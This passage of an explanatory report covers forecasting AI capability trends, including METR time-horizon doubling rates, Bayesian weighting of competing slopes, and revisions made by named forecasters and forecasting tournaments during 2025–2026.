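A new legal duty to report incidents also creates an artificial jump in the number recorded. The UK's data protection regulator received about 3,300 reports of personal data breaches in the year from April 2017, and about 14,000 in the first year after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation made reporting compulsory in May 2018. Breaches themselves are unlikely to have quadrupled. A similar effect could distort European cyber statistics for autumn 2026, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the date from which manufacturers must report flaws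 in their products that attackers are exploiting.

The jump is harder to recognise when companies comply gradually. Suppose 1,000 breaches happen every month, and the share that companies report climbs from 20% to 60% over the first six months of a new law. Monthly reports rise from 200 to 600, which looks like growth of 20% a month. An analyst who allows only for a single jump on the day the law took effect will mistake the rest of the rise for a trend in breaches.

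The safest course is to start a new baseline once compliance has stabilized. Regulators can help by recording both when each incident happened and when it was reported, and by publishing monthly counts. California's law requires only a yearly summary, starting in 2027, and a yearly total would not reveal a rise as abrupt as Japan's until long after it began.

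## How do forecasters tell a new trend from a blip?

A capability test gives early warning only if someone extrapolates from its past results, and the forecast depends on how much of the record they use. At the end of 2025, the longest published time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but roughly every four months since 2024. Extending the seven-month trend over the next 13 months gives a horizon of about 18 hours, while extending the four-month trend gives about 48.

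The long-run slope is based on more models and has the smaller error, but it may describe a period that has ended. The recent slope is up to date, but it is based on few models, and forecasters picked out that stretch because it looked unusual, which tends to exaggerate the change. Forecasters can limit the error by blending the two forecasts. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 29 hours, which would be off by 0.7 doublings if either slope proved right, compared with 1.4 for a forecast that used the wrong slope.

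### How much one release should count

Bayes' rule gives the weights for the blend. A forecaster starts with odds on the faster trend and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two trends predicted the new reading:

ratio = exp[(e₇² − e₄²) ÷ 2σ²]

Here e₇ and e₄ are the gaps between the reading and the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, and σ is the measurement error, all in doublings. Suppose the starting point is known exactly and σ is 0.8. That error is realistic for a new frontier model, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies about 0.9.

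| Measured gain | Seven-month trend predicts | Four-month trend predicts | Ratio for the faster trend | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 doublings in 6 months | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | 32% |
| 4.5 doublings in 18 months | 2.6 | 4.5 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 82% |

The first gain is twice what the old trend predicts, but it is weak evidence of a faster trend because, after six months, the two trends' predictions differ by less than the measurement error. That difference grows with time, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows with the square of the difference. A reading exactly on the faster line would be 1.4 times as likely under the faster trend as under the old one after six months, 3.6 times as likely after a year and 18 times as likely after 18 months.

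A forecaster who is 65% sure of the faster trend would expect 2.6 doublings over the following year, compared with 3 on the faster trend and 1.7 on the slower one.

The evidence is weaker if the starting reading also has an error of 0.8 doublings, which lowers the ratios to 1.4 and 4.3. The forecaster may also have left out the right explanation. Suppose the horizon jumped once by a full doubling and then went back to doubling every seven months. After 18 months, a gain of 4.5 doublings favours the four-month trend over this history by only 2 to 1, so the 18 to 1 ratio against the old line is much weaker support for a steeper slope than it seems.

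### Forecasts that were too slow

Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026 and reviewed it weeks later in the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Cotra expected the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because progress might have sped up. A forecast of 24 hours corresponds to a weight of about 30% on the faster of the two slopes.

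Then METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that ten months of progress were still to come.

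That release was weak evidence about the slope, since a rise from 5.3 to 12 hours in two and a half months favours a four-month doubling time over a seven-month one by only about 1.3 to 1. It had a much larger effect on the starting point. From 12 hours in February, even the slow trend would reach 32 hours by December, and the fast one 68. But if the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the slow trend would reach only 14. Reaching 100 hours by December required the 12-hour estimate to be right and the doubling time to fall to 3.3 months.

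By November, the best model on METR's updated tasks could handle tasks about a working week long. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the revised guess. It also amounts to three doublings in the year since Opus 4.5, which fits the four-month trend and suggests that the Opus 4.6 reading was somewhat too high. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between and the November figure is rough.

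Cotra's January range was probably too narrow. It amounts to a standard deviation of about 0.85 doublings, but METR's interval for Opus 4.5 at the time implied an error of about 0.9 doublings in the starting point alone. Adding uncertainty about the slope would widen the range to about 13 to 46 hours.

The horizon may also stop following a steady trend as tasks get longer. A team can split a month-long project into parts, though it can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If AI agents can also divide up long projects, Cotra argues, those that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. The horizon would then rise sharply without any sudden gain in the underlying skill, and neither slope would help predict it.

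The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate its own development, changed direction twice. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI that assists people, counts against that change, at least for Anthropic.

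Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised its forecasts in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A 12-hour horizon would take 21 months to reach a working month of 167 hours if it doubled every 5.5 months, but 15 months if it doubled every 4.

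One reason for the revision was METR's new task set, which had shortened the estimated doubling time mostly by re-measuring models that forecasters already knew about. The update therefore reflects corrected measurements as well as new information about progress. A forecaster who treated all of it as new evidence of acceleration would revise their forecast too much.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has revised his forecasts in public more often than most. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks models can complete would keep doubling every 170 days, and projected that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. If each doubling took four months, models would get there in less than three years. Greenblatt was wary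 of extrapolating so far, partly because growth in computing power might slow by then and task length might start to grow faster than exponentially.

Greenblatt also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reversed this forecast, predicting faster progress. It reports that Greenblatt had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they appeared to be about 20 times as long. Recording the error this precisely shows which part of the forecast to fix.

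It was harder to judge how much AI itself was speeding up progress. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive at the start of April, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because computing power limits progress, engineering is only part of the work, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

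METR's attribution for Anthropic in October implies a factor of about 1.6. The estimates are six months apart and cover different companies, so not all of the difference is error. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report moved so many forecasts, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Forecasters who took that estimate seriously had little left to revise in November.

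### Claims that progress had stopped

Forecasters have also mistaken noise for a plateau. In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators concluded that overall AI progress was stalling. But the first reasoning model had come out two months earlier, and Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up on three of its four capability indicators. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it ironic that people were talking about a wall in pretraining just as the faster trend began.

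The claim about pretraining may have been right for a while, but it was a mistake to treat pretraining as the only source of progress. Even the narrower claim looks weaker since the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger model whose gains outsiders attribute partly to pretraining.

The public made a different mistake about GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the model was exactly on the existing trend, but people saw it as a flop because they compared it with their hopes for a model of that name. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours, 1.8 doublings above Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out less than six months earlier. The first row of the Bayesian example has the same gain, so the supposed plateau was weak evidence for the faster trend.

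Doubts lasted into the autumn of 2025. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. By December, after Opus 4.5 came out, he was comparing them to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin spent the same weeks researching a video about why experts' forecasts had grown more cautious, and published it after opinion had become more optimistic. He now calls it perhaps his worst-timed work.

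Steady progress can produce such a reversal because usefulness depends on completing every step of a task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it.

| Mistakes per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

Each row halves the error rate, so the pace is constant on a logarithmic scale. But a user who delegates work only when it succeeds more than half the time would find the first two models useless and the third a breakthrough. Wiblin offers a similar explanation for December 2025 and notes that developers had not visibly solved any of the problems that sceptics thought were holding agents back. User reports are good evidence that models have become useful, but they are a poor guide to how fast models were improving before or after that point.

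### Is the fast pace temporary?

A forecaster who accepts that progress sped up can still expect it to slow down again. The most detailed argument for a slowdown is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). It uses OpenAI's published charts to compare two ways of improving reasoning models. One is to spend more computing power on reinforcement learning (RL) during training, and the other is to let the finished model think for longer. Raising a score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more thinking but about 10,000 times more RL. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL.

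Developers had been able to do this because they started with very little RL. When RL used 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord thought the leading developers were close to that point. He thought one more jump beyond GPT-5 was possible, but that further gains from RL would then require large increases in total computing power.

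More than a year later, progress has not slowed. Opus 4.5 came out within weeks of Ord's essay, and by November 2026 METR's horizons were reportedly doubling every 3.6 months. Ord's arithmetic may still be right, because developers keep their RL spending secret and may have found more efficient ways to use RL. Greenblatt says larger pretraining runs also contributed, and METR says AI's help with research did too. Ord made a good case that one source of progress was running out, but a forecast of a slowdown also has to show that nothing will replace it.

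Wiblin made a related argument in January 2026, suggesting that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models think for longer. Developers would have to pay for that extra thinking every time someone used a model, so AI could soon cost more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, the cost of a successful AI run had stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking more mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. Wiblin partly withdrew the argument, though he cautions that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

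In July Wiblin also attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to an unusually large pretraining run, and thought Anthropic had since returned to its old pace. He cautioned that this rested on only two data points, and METR's November assessment found a faster pace.

One argument for a slowdown is still untested. Wiblin expects that by about 2030 AI companies will be buying such a large share of the world's chips and memory that they can no longer grow by taking supply from phones and games. The record so far is not evidence against this limit, because developers have not reached it.

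### Panels and tournaments

Forecasting tournaments record many people's probabilities before the outcome is known, so nobody can adjust them afterwards. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and AI experts how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

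The experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts by that ratio. This is only one question, though, and several questions about AI would not provide independent evidence, because a single faster-than-expected trend would make everyone's forecasts too low on all of them. Both groups thought the outcome unlikely, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped much.

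Researchers can also ask panels for conditional forecasts, which show how people would interpret evidence that does not yet exist. In August 2025, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. At that pace, each year would bring as much change as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

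This design commits people to an update before they know which way it will go, but it works only if events happen in the order the question assumes. At Anthropic, progress nearly doubled while people still led the research, so the acceleration came before the panel's condition was met and stayed below its threshold. More useful questions would have included smaller speed-ups and more than one way they could happen.

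In surveys, many people who use AI at work extend trends cautiously. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027. They were forecasting 25% growth after a year of 54% growth. Another 54% would bring the multiplier to 3.1, and even the same absolute increase would bring it to 2.7.

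They may be right to expect a slowdown, and METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, possibly because they remembered earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That caution is reasonable in a self-report, but it may be part of why they were surprised by what their colleagues found inside Anthropic.

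### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

To avoid being swayed by the current mood, forecasters can write down a rule for updating before the next model comes out. For example, they might start with a 20% probability that horizons double every four months instead of every seven, assume a measurement error of 0.8 doublings, and change the headline forecast when the probability passes 80%. If readings at 6, 12 and 18 months all fell exactly on the faster trend, the probability would rise to 26%, then 56%, then 96%.

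Under this rule, the forecast would change after a lasting shift but not after one exciting release. If the faster trend were real, though, the forecaster would keep publishing the slower forecast for a year and a half. Stating the probability at every step would help, since readers could prepare for the faster trend before it became the more likely one. The calculation assumes independent errors, but METR tests all its models on largely the same tasks, so three readings provide less evidence than the formula implies, and the final 96% is too high.

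Todd did something similar in spring 2026, after Mythos Preview. He judged that a single data point should barely change the best estimate of the trend. He listed other explanations for the jump, including chance and an unusually large training run, and named the indicators that would distinguish between them over the next three months. These included the scores of the next one or two big models, Anthropic's revenue and the price of renting chips.

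By July, the indicators conflicted. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May, and its growth had not fallen back towards OpenAI's rate. According to Wiblin, the price of renting an older Nvidia chip had risen by 50% since December, compared with the 30% that Todd had recorded in the spring. But the benchmark scores of the next released models returned to Anthropic's old trend line, which suggested that the jump was a blip. Forecasters had reason to keep both possibilities open, and Anthropic's unreleased models later supported the faster trend.

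The indicators also have to come from separate measurements. Todd compared two charts of Mythos Preview, one placing it on the public ECI trend and the other far above Anthropic's own trend. A reader pointed out that both used Anthropic's scores, which someone had converted to the public scale for the first chart. The two charts therefore showed the same measurement against different baselines.

*Over eight months of progress in two* works out what one reading would imply. It takes the middle of Anthropic's range of slope ratios, about 3, and cuts the doubling time from three months to one. Mythos Preview would then have had a horizon of about 87 hours, and by the end of 2026 the best model would handle tasks of 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work. That is about 280 times the working week that METR's tasks showed in November. The post presents this as a hypothetical and says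 the jump is probably an outlier.

One outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, so old forecasts need to be scored in groups. Cotra also gave a 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that does not happen, the forecast will look good, but a forecast of 1% would have looked slightly better. Among 50 forecasts of 10%, about five should come true. If 15 do, the forecaster's probabilities were too low, since chance would almost never produce so large a gap, provided the questions do not all depend on the same trend.
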